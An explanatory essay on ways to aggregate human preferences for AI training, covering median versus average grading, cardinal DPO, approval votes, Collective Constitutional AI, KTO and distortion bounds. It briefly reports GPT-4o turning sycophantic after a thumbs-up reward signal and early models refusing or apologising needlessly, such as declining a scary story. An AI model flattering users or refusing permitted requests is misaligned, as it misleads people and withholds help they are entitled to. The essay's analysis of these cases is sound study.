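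Their main objection to adding scores comes from measurement theory. An average makes sense only if one point means the same amount everywhere on the scale, as one degree does on a thermometer. Sports judges' scores don't meet this condition, because it is much harder for a diver to go from 9 to 9.5 than from 4.5 to 5. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki describe how much work it takes to build a scale that meets it. In the decathlon, cutting a 100-meter time from 12 seconds to 11 earns 210 points, and cutting it from 11 to 10 earns 235, because the second improvement is harder. Denmark numbered its passing grades 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12, apparently so that equal stretches of the scale would hold equal shares of students. An ordinary 0-to-10 survey question isn't calibrated in this way.

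When ratings are averaged, the numbers assigned to the grades can decide the winner. Suppose the ratings in the 51–49 example stand for five verbal grades, and someone renumbers them from 0, 3, 6, 7 and 10 to 0, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The grades keep their order, but the winner by average changes from B to C, which now has 8.00 against 5.92 for B and 4.59 for A. A has the highest median under both numberings. Balinski and Laraki prove that, given some basic conditions, the only rules for combining many grades into one that give the same grade under every such renumbering are those that pick a fixed position in the sorted list, such as the middle.

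Majority judgment avoids Arrow's impossibility the same way score voting does. Balinski and Laraki start from standard conditions for majority rule between two candidates, such as treating all voters alike, and add that the result must be a consistent ordering that doesn't change when other candidates enter or leave. With three or more candidates, no method based on rankings meets all the conditions. If voters submit grades instead, infinitely many methods do, including majority judgment and every system that adds points. Arrow's theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the median to the average. Both also need voters to share a common language of grades, as the first section explained.

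Every method that meets these conditions depends only on how many of each grade a candidate received, not on who gave them. Such a method can overrule a majority even with just two candidates. Balinski and Laraki think majority rule is at fault in these cases, and *Judge* gives a small example.

| Share of voters | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Good | Pass |
| 35% | Good | Bad |
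| 35% | Pass | Good |
| 25% | Bad | Pass |

The first candidate has more "Good" grades than the second (40% against 35%) and fewer "Bad" ones (25% against 35%). Yet 60% of voters grade the second candidate higher, each by only one grade, while 35% grade the first "Good" and the second "Bad". The first candidate wins under both majority judgment and score voting, so Dahl's passionate minority prevails under both methods.

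The median often fails to protect a minority from a large harm. In the medicine example, the median rating in the first public is 7 for the short reply and 6 for the reply with the warning, so majority judgment picks the short reply and the 20 people at risk lose. In the 51–49 example it picks A, which 49 people rate at zero. Balinski and Laraki intend this. They call two candidates polarized when no voter grades both of them higher than another voter does, and they prove that majority judgment then agrees with majority rule, leaving aside ties and scales too coarse to show people's preferences. They consider this a strength because such voters can't reach a consensus and have the most to gain from exaggerating. But the argument from a large harm to a few people therefore supports the average much more than the median.

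The two rules also rank real candidates differently. In a 2012 poll on the French presidential election, both Marine Le Pen of the far right and Philippe Poutou of the far left had a median grade of "Poor". Majority judgment breaks such a tie by comparing the shares of voters who graded each candidate above and below the median, and the largest of these four shares decides. Here it was the 47.6% who graded Le Pen below "Poor", so she finished behind Poutou, whom 45.7% had graded below "Poor". Averaging the grades as points from 0 to 6 puts Le Pen ahead, with 1.73 to Poutou's 1.02 on Balinski and Laraki's figures. Majority judgment gave no weight to the fact that about 23% of voters had graded Le Pen "Very Good" or better, compared with 6% for Poutou.

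Balinski and Laraki concede that majority judgment can fail to elect a Condorcet winner and that a voter can occasionally get a better result by not voting. They reply that no method can both guarantee a Condorcet winner's victory and meet their conditions on consistency and independence. They say the second problem arises less often in practice than a tie in an ordinary majority vote.

### When one model must answer every prompt

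The examples so far involve people who disagree, but Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons leave out something essential even when there is only one person to satisfy.

A language model answers many prompts, and training that improves some answers can worsen others, so a developer has to choose between whole models. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer. The other slightly improves the wording of two unrelated answers, which is worth 0.2 units each. Someone who compares the models' answers prompt by prompt prefers the second model in two of the three comparisons, although the first is better by 99.6 units overall.

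No training method that receives only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always find the model the developer likes best. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the other. Two developers can agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that each prefers a different model overall. Their comparisons are identical, so any such training method will return the same model for both, and one of them will get the model she likes less. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the two developers would agree on all of them.

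Such trade-offs occur in actual training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. The average error fell, but error rose on 27% of the examples.

How often people choose one reply over another reflects how clear the difference is, not how much it matters. This is a problem for defenders of comparisons who argue that the Bradley–Terry model can recover strength of preference from those frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns both improvements about the same gap. Most datasets also compare each pair of replies only once, which is not enough to estimate a frequency for that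 pair.

The theorem covers comparisons between replies to the same prompt. A developer could instead ask which of two whole models someone prefers, and in the proof one such choice would be enough to identify the preferred model. Whitfill and Slocum object that this is impractical, since a person might need weeks to decide between two chatbots. They also suggest that future work could infer strength of preference from choices between lotteries, which are pairwise choices too. The result therefore counts against the comparisons developers usually collect, but not against every possible forced choice.

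### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum also avoid ordinary rating scales and measure strength of preference in money instead. Like Balinski and Laraki, they doubt that the points on a rating scale are evenly spaced. They note that 5 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5, whereas $5 is worth five times as much as $1. A respondent picks the better of two replies and states the most she would pay to get it instead of the worse one, which economists call her willingness to pay. Because this method adds a number to a pairwise choice, evidence about it is relevant to whether developers should record strength of preference, but we can learn little from it about scoring replies one at a time.

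Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. The replies came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena. For part of the data, labelers expressed each value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. They said that adding a value took roughly 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In one high-value pair, one reply was a full answer about data structures and the other was what looks like a spreadsheet error code. In a low-value pair, both replies correctly explained the term "nuclear family".

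To use the values in training, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry objective with

L(r) = Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where y′ is the preferred reply to prompt x, y is the other reply, and w is the stated value of getting y′ instead of y. The gap between the two rewards now has to match w. When two replies start with equal rewards, the Bradley–Terry objective pushes them apart equally hard whatever the difference is worth. The new objective pushes in proportion to w, so an improvement worth $5 gets 50 times the push of one worth 10 cents.

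The same change works for DPO, and Whitfill and Slocum call the result cardinal DPO, or CDPO. CDPO computes each reward from the language model itself as β · log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)). To get this expression, solve the first section's formula for the trained model for r and drop a constant, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Here β is the inverse of the first section's β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximizing rewards learned from these values finds the developer's preferred model if the data cover every prompt and reply and the values are accurate.

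To check whether the stated values were mostly noise, Whitfill and Slocum compared both methods' reward gaps with stated values that neither method had seen in training. The squared error was 56% smaller for CDPO than for DPO. CDPO had an advantage because it had trained on values of the same kind, but that training could not have helped much if the values were pure noise.

### What the values changed in training

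Whitfill and Slocum tested which training method picks the model people want. They used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that a person could judge the choice between them. Labelers compared the replies and also stated values, and each method used those answers to set the mix of the two models. The labelers also said which model they preferred as a whole, and a method was counted as right if it gave that model more weight.

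| Cases | CDPO right | DPO right |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| The 48 where the methods disagreed | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The overall gap is 28 cases. The percentages for the 48 disagreements add up to more than 100 because both models counted as right when a labeler had no preference between them. This experiment is the paper's best evidence that people can state strength of preference accurately enough to be useful. It may overstate the benefit somewhat, since Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results.

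In another experiment, an existing reward model stood in for people and assigned a "true" value to every reply. CDPO used the exact differences in value between replies, while DPO used only which reply was better. The language model trained with CDPO earned 50% more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO version after 14,000. Most of the advantage came from pairs with medium or large differences. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal data would be worth having even if a developer could collect only a tenth as much of it. This conclusion holds only if people's reported preferences are about as accurate as the reward model's values.

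They then trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the labelers' own answers.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the reply that the labeler preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
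| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

On ordinary preferences, both methods did barely better than chance. CDPO did better where the labelers had stated higher values and where another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the difference more important. These gains are small, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error. The results also depend heavily on how far training is allowed to move the model from its starting point. When they loosened that limit, CDPO favored the preferred reply 65% of the time and DPO 50%. When they tightened it, both fell to 34%. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between the methods.

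CDPO was clearly worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum don't report how many pairs they compared on style, but the two percentages match 6 out of 9 and 5 out of 9, so the sample may have been tiny. They accept the loss because they think DPO wastes effort on less important stylistic improvements. Style may matter more in a public consultation than they allow. A respondent might pay almost nothing to remove a preachy sentence from one reply, yet care a good deal about whether an assistant used by millions of people preaches.

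### From one developer to a public

Whitfill and Slocum say that they aren't solving a problem of social choice. The preference in their theorem belongs to a single developer, who can reasonably decide that a medical error matters more than a typo. The theorem doesn't show how to weigh one citizen's concern against another's, which requires strength of preference to be comparable between people.

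The labelers stated what they would pay for a reply without actually paying it. Whitfill and Slocum agree that real payments would be better, but say economists have often found stated and real payments to be fairly similar. That finding may not apply to labelers pricing answers to strangers' questions.

Money also gives more influence to people who have more of it. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many they have, which is reasonable for one person and small sums. But a rich respondent can offer more than a poorer one for an improvement they want less. Suppose everyone in the 51–49 example would pay $1 for each point of difference between A and B. The 51 would offer $204 in total for A, and the 49 would offer $490 for B. If the 51 were richer and paid $3 a point, they would offer $612 and A would win.

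Whitfill and Slocum partly deal with this by dividing each labeler's values by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. This removes the effect of being richer, but also the effect of caring more than others do. They justify it with a proof that multiplying all of a person's rewards by the same positive number leaves her preferences unchanged. But when a developer averages several people's values, those multipliers determine how much each person counts. If each person in the 51–49 example had given only those three ratings, dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation would make C the winner and move B from first place to last.

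Whitfill and Slocum observe that the labelers' combined values, after rescaling, form a smooth distribution with a single peak, which they take as a sign that merging the values caused no serious problem. But agreement was only about 67% on a small set of pairs that several labelers judged.

For future work, they suggest giving each respondent a fixed budget to spend on improvements. Equal budgets would remove the advantage of wealth, as they do in quadratic voting, where everyone gets the same number of credits to buy votes and each additional vote takes more credits. Equal budgets would also build in the assumption that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, which Ge and colleagues needed to recover average satisfaction from one comparison per person. The 20 people at risk from the medicines would have the same budget as everyone else, though they could spend most of it on the warning.

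## The case for approval votes

A yes-or-no vote on whether each reply is acceptable could also protect the 20 people who need the warning about the medicines, without prices or budgets. Suppose people accept any reply they would rate 6 or more.

| Public | Accept the short reply | Accept the reply with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | 20 |

With approval votes, the reply with the warning wins in the first public and loses in the second, as it does with mean ratings. Pairwise choices gave the same 80–20 split in both publics. An approval vote is coarser than a rating, but it shows whether someone finds an option acceptable, which a pairwise choice doesn't.

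Approval votes also suit long lists. Respondents read one option at a time and can accept several or none. Each answer is usable on its own, so a thousand people can judge a thousand options between them even if each person sees only a few dozen. Nobody could rank a thousand options. Pairwise choices can also cover a long list when each person sees only a small part of it, but they would produce a winner even if everyone disliked every option.

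### Brams and Fishburn's argument

The classic argument for approval voting comes from elections. In *Approval Voting*, Brams and Fishburn (1978) compared it with other single-ballot systems in which voters don't rank the candidates. They proved that it is the most sincere of these systems and the least open to strategic voting.

They also show that when voters sort candidates into two classes, good and bad, and are indifferent within each, approval voting is the only system of this kind that guarantees victory to a Condorcet winner. To see why it does so, suppose x voters approve only Ann, y approve only Bob, and z approve both. Ann beats Bob head to head if x is greater than y. She then also has more approvals, since she has x + z and he has y + z. A candidate who beats every rival head to head must therefore have the most approvals. *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2014)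 notes that such voters also can't gain by misstating their views.

Approval voting also reduces vote-splitting. When each voter can name only one candidate, an extreme candidate can win because two moderates divide the moderate vote. Under approval voting, moderate voters can support both (Brams 1988, *Does Approval Voting Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*). Lists of rules for an AI have a similar problem because people propose many near-copies, such as "The AI should be honest", "The AI should tell the truth" and "Ai should not lie". If each person could pick only one rule, supporters of honesty would split their votes among these three, and a less popular idea could win.

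The title of Brams's article raises the worry that approval voting favors bland compromises. Option C in the 51–49 example is such a compromise, since everybody accepts it and nobody likes it best. But an option like that has much to recommend it when everyone has to share the same assistant. Approval voting has also had some practical use. Four scientific and engineering societies, with several hundred thousand members between them, first used it in 1987 and 1988, according to *Going from theory to practice* (Brams and Fishburn, 2005).

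### Where people draw the line

Most people have more than two levels of liking. The respondent who rates A at 7, C at 6 and B at 3 could honestly approve A alone or both A and C. In the 51–49 example, the outcome depends on whether respondents approve options they would rate 6 or only those they would rate 7, on a scale they never see. A gets 51 approvals either way, so C wins if at least 52 people approve options at 6, and A wins if 50 or fewer do.

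An approval vote also counts a weak objection the same as a strong one. If everyone in the first medicine example sets their approval threshold at 7 instead of 6, the short reply wins by 80 to 20, even though 80 people reject the warning because it is slightly tedious and 20 reject the short reply because it could harm them.

Developers can reduce the first problem by asking "Would it be acceptable for a public assistant to do this?" instead of "Do you approve?", because the more specific question gives people more of a shared standard. Differences between harsh and lenient judges can also change an option's total by at most one point per person. The loss of intensity is harder to fix, because asking how strongly people approve turns the vote into a rating.

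### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that develops ways for the public to shape AI, used approval votes to write a constitution and trained a model on it. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues believe this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, aiming for a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. Its records did not allow matching by race. To take part, people had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, more people submitted nonsense or strayed off topic. The filter probably left the sample with too many people interested in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed it would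 not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of ChatGPT don't read about or discuss it.

Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. They voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on one statement at a time, and could add their own statements after 30 votes. The organizers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, although their totals give an average of 38.

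The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that this kind of training could not meet, which left 275 statements. Comparing every pair once would have taken 37,675 choices, almost as many as all the votes people cast. If people had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139.

According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the team built a prototype on All Our Ideas, a website where people choose between pairs of statements, but abandoned it at the last minute and used Polis instead. They chose Polis mainly because both organizations had worked with its team before, so the choice is not evidence that approval votes work better.

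### Consensus across groups

If developers simply counted approvals, a large group could outvote a small one on every statement. Polis tries to prevent this by first looking for groups in the votes. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this consultation it found two. Each statement s then gets a score called group-aware consensus (GAC):

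GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does.

Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Agree overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
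| X | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.59 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 0.74 |

X has more approvals, but Y scores higher because the small group's 60% lowers X's score. Group size makes no difference, so a group of 30 people would have the same effect as a group of 300.

In the 51–49 example, with the two camps as the groups, C scores 1 and A and B score 0 if everyone draws the line at 6. If everyone draws it at 7, all three options score 0, although A would win a plain count with 51 approvals. The score can therefore show a lack of consensus, but the developers still have to decide what the assistant does.

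A minority that the clustering doesn't detect gets no special protection. Suppose a statement would harm people with a particular disability, who make up 10% of each group, and everyone else agrees with it. It scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which was high enough to enter the constitution.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) want a guarantee for every possible group, whether or not an algorithm has identified it. Under their standard, 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it, and larger groups need to agree on fewer alternatives. This standard requires respondents to pick their least favorite statement from a set or choose between two statements, because yes-or-no answers aren't enough.

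### From votes to a trained model

The researchers had to choose how high a score a statement needed, because the votes don't determine it. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, mainly to reduce the risk that training would fail. The cut-off was a GAC of 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. With two groups, a statement reaches it if just over 85% of each group agrees, or if 95% of one and about 76% of the other do.

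The researchers then merged similar statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles alongside the company's own 58. Merging prevented an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. But Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and isn't sure the team made the right choice.

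Constitutional AI also needs principles that a model can use to compare two replies, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This changes the meaning, because someone can agree that an AI should be respectful without wanting every reply to be as respectful as possible. Another principle favors the "least scary" response, and the trained model refused to tell a very scary story about death. People who don't want an AI to frighten its users may still want it to write horror stories on request.

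Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions to measure the effect of the new one. They also asked paid raters to talk with two models at once and pick the better replies. Elo scores summarize those choices, with an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2, set at zero.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
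| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The gap in harmlessness is barely statistically significant and means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant differences in these scores.

The clearest difference was in bias. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it, the model trained on the public's principles did better in all nine categories, including disability and religion. The improvement for disability was relatively large, perhaps because the public had asked for accessibility and Anthropic's constitution didn't specifically mention it. Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small.

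The public's emphasis on objectivity also seems to have affected the model's answers. The model trained on the public constitution explained the evidence for the moon landing when asked whether it was faked, while the other model declined to take a view. But the model with the public constitution refused political survey questions more often. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, even though Americans had written its principles.

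These results compare the public's principles with a company's. No group of participants answered in another format, so the results don't show whether ratings or pairwise choices would have produced a better constitution.

### When approved principles conflict

The public constitution includes principles about being as helpful as possible, encouraging unlawful acts as little as possible, respecting human autonomy and discouraging self-harm. People's votes don't show which principle should take priority when two conflict. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model and weighted every principle equally, although they think some probably matter more to people than others.

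An approval vote can test whether people put one principle above another if the statement names both. Two of the organizers' own statements did this. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached enough agreement across the two groups, so the constitution includes neither. Covering every pair of the 75 principles would take at least 2,775 such statements. Even then, agreement would not show how much of one principle people would give up for the other.

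Selecting statements by consensus makes this problem worse, because it removes the divisive ones, on which developers may most need guidance. Some of the remaining statements are very vague and easy to agree with, such as one favoring the response with "the most good qualities" and another favoring the "most acceptable" response. Huang and colleagues found little polarization and hope that public input could transcend partisan divides, but this vagueness probably explains some of the agreement. They recognize that people may accept a principle and still disagree about how to apply it.

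Developers had to settle at least one important priority themselves. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" by apologizing for previous harmful replies. The team found that the training data put too much weight on harmlessness and reduced that weight after consulting human evaluations. This adjustment, which the public never voted on, partly determined the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

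In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested a process that gives the public more control over the finished text. It also looks for consensus across groups, but experts and the public then revise the draft policy before a final vote, so people have a chance to notice if two clauses conflict.

### What changed in later consultations

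The Collective Intelligence Project has since put more emphasis on trade-offs. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that the project held six "Global Dialogues" in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Participants considered trade-offs and disagreements before giving their views. Some results still measure agreement with a statement, but the statement can include a trade-off. For example, 28% agreed that an AI should go against existing rules or authorities when its calculations show that doing so would give a better result.

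The organization also turns the answers into tests of existing models instead of a constitution for a new one. In one project, about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI. The project produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the replies. What people are agreeing to is clearer with specific prompts than with a principle such as "be unbiased".

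Anthropic has moved to other formats. In late 2025 it surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI in general (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents had to prioritize their hopes by choosing the top three from a list of 17. For possible harms, they marked as many of 20 as concerned them and then rated their worry on a five-point scale. Curing diseases was a top-three hope for 48%, and 64% were worried about job losses, but Anthropic warns that these figures aren't comparable because the question formats differed. It also found that where Americans disagreed, they mostly differed in how strongly they held their views. A vote to agree or disagree would have hidden much of that difference.

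The 84-page constitution of January 2026 also suits approval votes less well than the old list of principles did. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a holistic document that explains the reasons behind its guidance. Such a document is harder to assemble from separately approved sentences than a list is.

Anthropic has also sought views through conversation. It interviewed about 81,000 Claude users with open-ended questions, and Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes these discussions might inform the constitution. They can explore conflicts between principles in more depth than a vote can, but Anthropic's staff decide what to take from them.

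### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Approval votes can also train a model directly. Many chatbots let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is an approval vote on a single reply. The Bradley–Terry fit and DPO need pairs of replies to the same prompt, so they can't use these votes in this form.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced a method in 2024 that can. They called it Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO computes a reward r(x, y) for each reply from the language model itself, as CDPO does. The reference point z is the average of this reward over the replies that the model currently gives. Training then minimizes the sum of these terms:

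- for an approved reply, w₊ · (1 − σ(r(x, y) − z))
- for a rejected reply, w₋ · (1 − σ(z − r(x, y)))

An approved reply therefore needs a reward above the reference point, and a rejected reply needs one below it. The weights w₊ and w₋ let developers count approvals and rejections differently. In experiments on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO.

KTO also contains an aggregation rule, which becomes visible when users disagree about the same reply. Suppose 60% approve it, 40% reject it and both weights are 1. If u stands for r − z, the average loss is

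0.6 · (1 − σ(u)) + 0.4 · σ(u) = 0.6 − 0.2 · σ(u)

This loss falls as u rises, so with the reference point held fixed, training raises the reply's reward for as long as it continues, even though 40% of users object. If w₋ is 2 instead, the loss becomes 0.6 + 0.2 · σ(u), and training lowers the reward. Training now raises a reply's reward only if more than two thirds of users approve of the reply. Developers therefore decide how large a majority a reply needs when they choose the weights, and how strongly anyone objects has no effect.

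### ChatGPT's agreeableness in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because the model had become too agreeable. The company first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The user ratings were therefore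 one of several possible causes, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

The yes-or-no format probably mattered less than what users were judging. A thumbs-up mostly records whether someone liked a reply at that moment. If flattery makes a reply more pleasant, the same person may also rate it 7 instead of 5, or choose it over a franker reply. OpenAI tests updates on a small number of users before release and looks at side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs, but these tests did not stop the release. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI also gave yes-or-no answers, but they were judging how an AI ought to behave, and they approved principles that favor truth and honesty.

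The format may still have contributed. A user who sees only one reply can't compare it with a franker one, and a thumbs-up can mean either "this was accurate" or "this made me feel good". Only some users click, whereas people in a consultation have agreed to answer. Developers could keep the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but change the question, for example by asking a week later whether the advice turned out to be right.

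## Whether strength of preference can be compared

A rule that ignores strength of preference can pick an option that benefits people much less than another would, and theorists have worked out how large that loss can be. The error from adding ratings that mean different things to different people is harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe how much a reply matters to someone else.

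### How much benefit choices can miss

A voting rule's loss in one population can be measured by dividing the highest average benefit of any option by the average benefit of the option the rule picks. If the ratings in the 51–49 example are true measures of benefit, B offers an average of 6.43 and majority voting elects A, which offers 3.57, so the ratio is 1.80. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean the rule always picks the option with the highest average benefit.

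Rankings don't record how much people stand to gain or lose. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that, without assumptions about people's benefits, every ranking-based rule that doesn't use chance has unbounded distortion, meaning that the best option's total benefit can be any number of times larger than the winner's. With many voters, no randomized rule has lower distortion than picking an option uniformly at random.

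Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get finite limits by assuming that people choose less consistently when less is at stake. Each person gets a benefit u between 0 and 1 from each reply, and chooses reply a over reply b with probability

σ(β · (u(a) − u(b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each person separately. β measures how strongly a person's choices depend on the difference in benefit between replies. It is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of training. At β = 5, someone who gets a benefit of 1 from one reply and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the better reply gives her a benefit of only 0.1, she picks it 62% of the time.

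When each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

however many people take part. At β = 5 this is about 2.53, so in the worst case people get about 40% of the average benefit they could have had.

The proof uses a population in which the best reply can't be identified from people's choices. In an example with β = 5, reply X is worth 1 to 19.9% of people and nothing to the rest. Every other reply is worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority. X has an average benefit of 0.199, compared with 0.080 for any other reply. But X wins only half of its comparisons, because the minority almost always chooses it and the majority chooses it 38% of the time. All the other pairs also split evenly, so the data don't show which reply is X, and a rule that guesses among many replies will nearly always miss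 it. The ratio of X's average benefit to that of any other reply is 2.48, and it approaches 2.53 as the majority's benefit shrinks toward zero.

The minority has ten times as much at stake as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from fifty-fifty. Choices can't become more consistent than 100%, so they understate strong preferences.

### What different training methods guarantee

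Maximal lotteries achieve this limit exactly. They choose a reply at random, with probabilities set so that no rival can beat the choice on average. Standard reward-model training ranks replies by Borda count and has a weaker guarantee.

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lotteries (the best possible guarantee) | Upper limit proved for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
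| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The Borda count's actual distortion may be lower than the figure in the last column, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice that of maximal lotteries. Asking each person for more comparisons doesn't improve the worst case for either rule.

The table covers the case where training can move the model as far as developers like. In practice, developers usually keep the model close to its starting point, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, most people like reply c best, but the starting model almost never writes it. Reply a is slightly useful to the majority, and reply b is very useful to a tiny minority. Respondents mostly compare a and b with c. The minority's votes give b a slightly better record against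 c than a's, so the reward model scores b above a. Training can't make c common without moving the model too far, so it makes b common instead, and almost nobody benefits. Nash learning from human feedback, the training version of maximal lotteries, keeps its guarantee in this setting.

Standard training may be better than this result suggests. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reanalyzed the result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for training that cuts off extreme rewards. According to the summary by Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, distortion grows only in proportion to β if the compared replies are drawn from the starting model's own output. That is the same rate as for maximal lotteries, although the exact figure may be higher. Much of the danger therefore comes from asking people about replies that the model wouldn't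 write.

### Losses with real ratings

All these figures are for the worst possible population. In the medicine example with the endangered minority, majority voting has a ratio of only 6.8 / 5.6 = 1.21.

Brodkey and colleagues measured losses on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees. They turned each of 3,369 people's ratings into one simulated comparison for training, then measured the benefit of the result on ratings held back from training. They also developed a method that serves different mixes of options to different, possibly overlapping groups. It guarantees every group the limit in the formula above, relative to the best single mix for that group. If a group's members share a favorite, its distortion approaches 1.

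| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off of six groups |
|---|---|
| Mix adapted to each person's groups | 1.08 |
| Maximal lottery for everyone | 1.28 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |

The simulated respondents always chose the coffee they had rated higher. In theory, losses in this case can be unlimited, but the actual losses were modest. However, the worst-off group did worse under a lottery trained on everyone's comparisons than under an untrained random choice, even though the trained lottery was better for the population as a whole.

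People may disagree more sharply about when an AI should refuse a request than about coffee. A chatbot could give different groups different replies, but that won't work for a developer who needs one rule for everyone. The experiment also counts a point from one coffee drinker as equal to a point from another, so it can't test that assumption.

Distortion also doesn't measure how evenly people share the benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare two replies, one worth 2 to everyone and the other worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about equality would prefer the first.

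### Inferring intensity from choices

Developers might recover some of the missing information without asking for ratings. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study what happens when the same person compares the same pair several times. If she picks a with probability p, the model gives

u(a) − u(b) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p))

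At β = 5, picking a in nine comparisons out of ten implies a difference of about 0.44, and picking it in all ten implies an infinite difference. Capping the estimate keeps it finite but introduces a bias that remains however many people take part. The number of times each person must repeat the comparison then grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit that developers want to detect.

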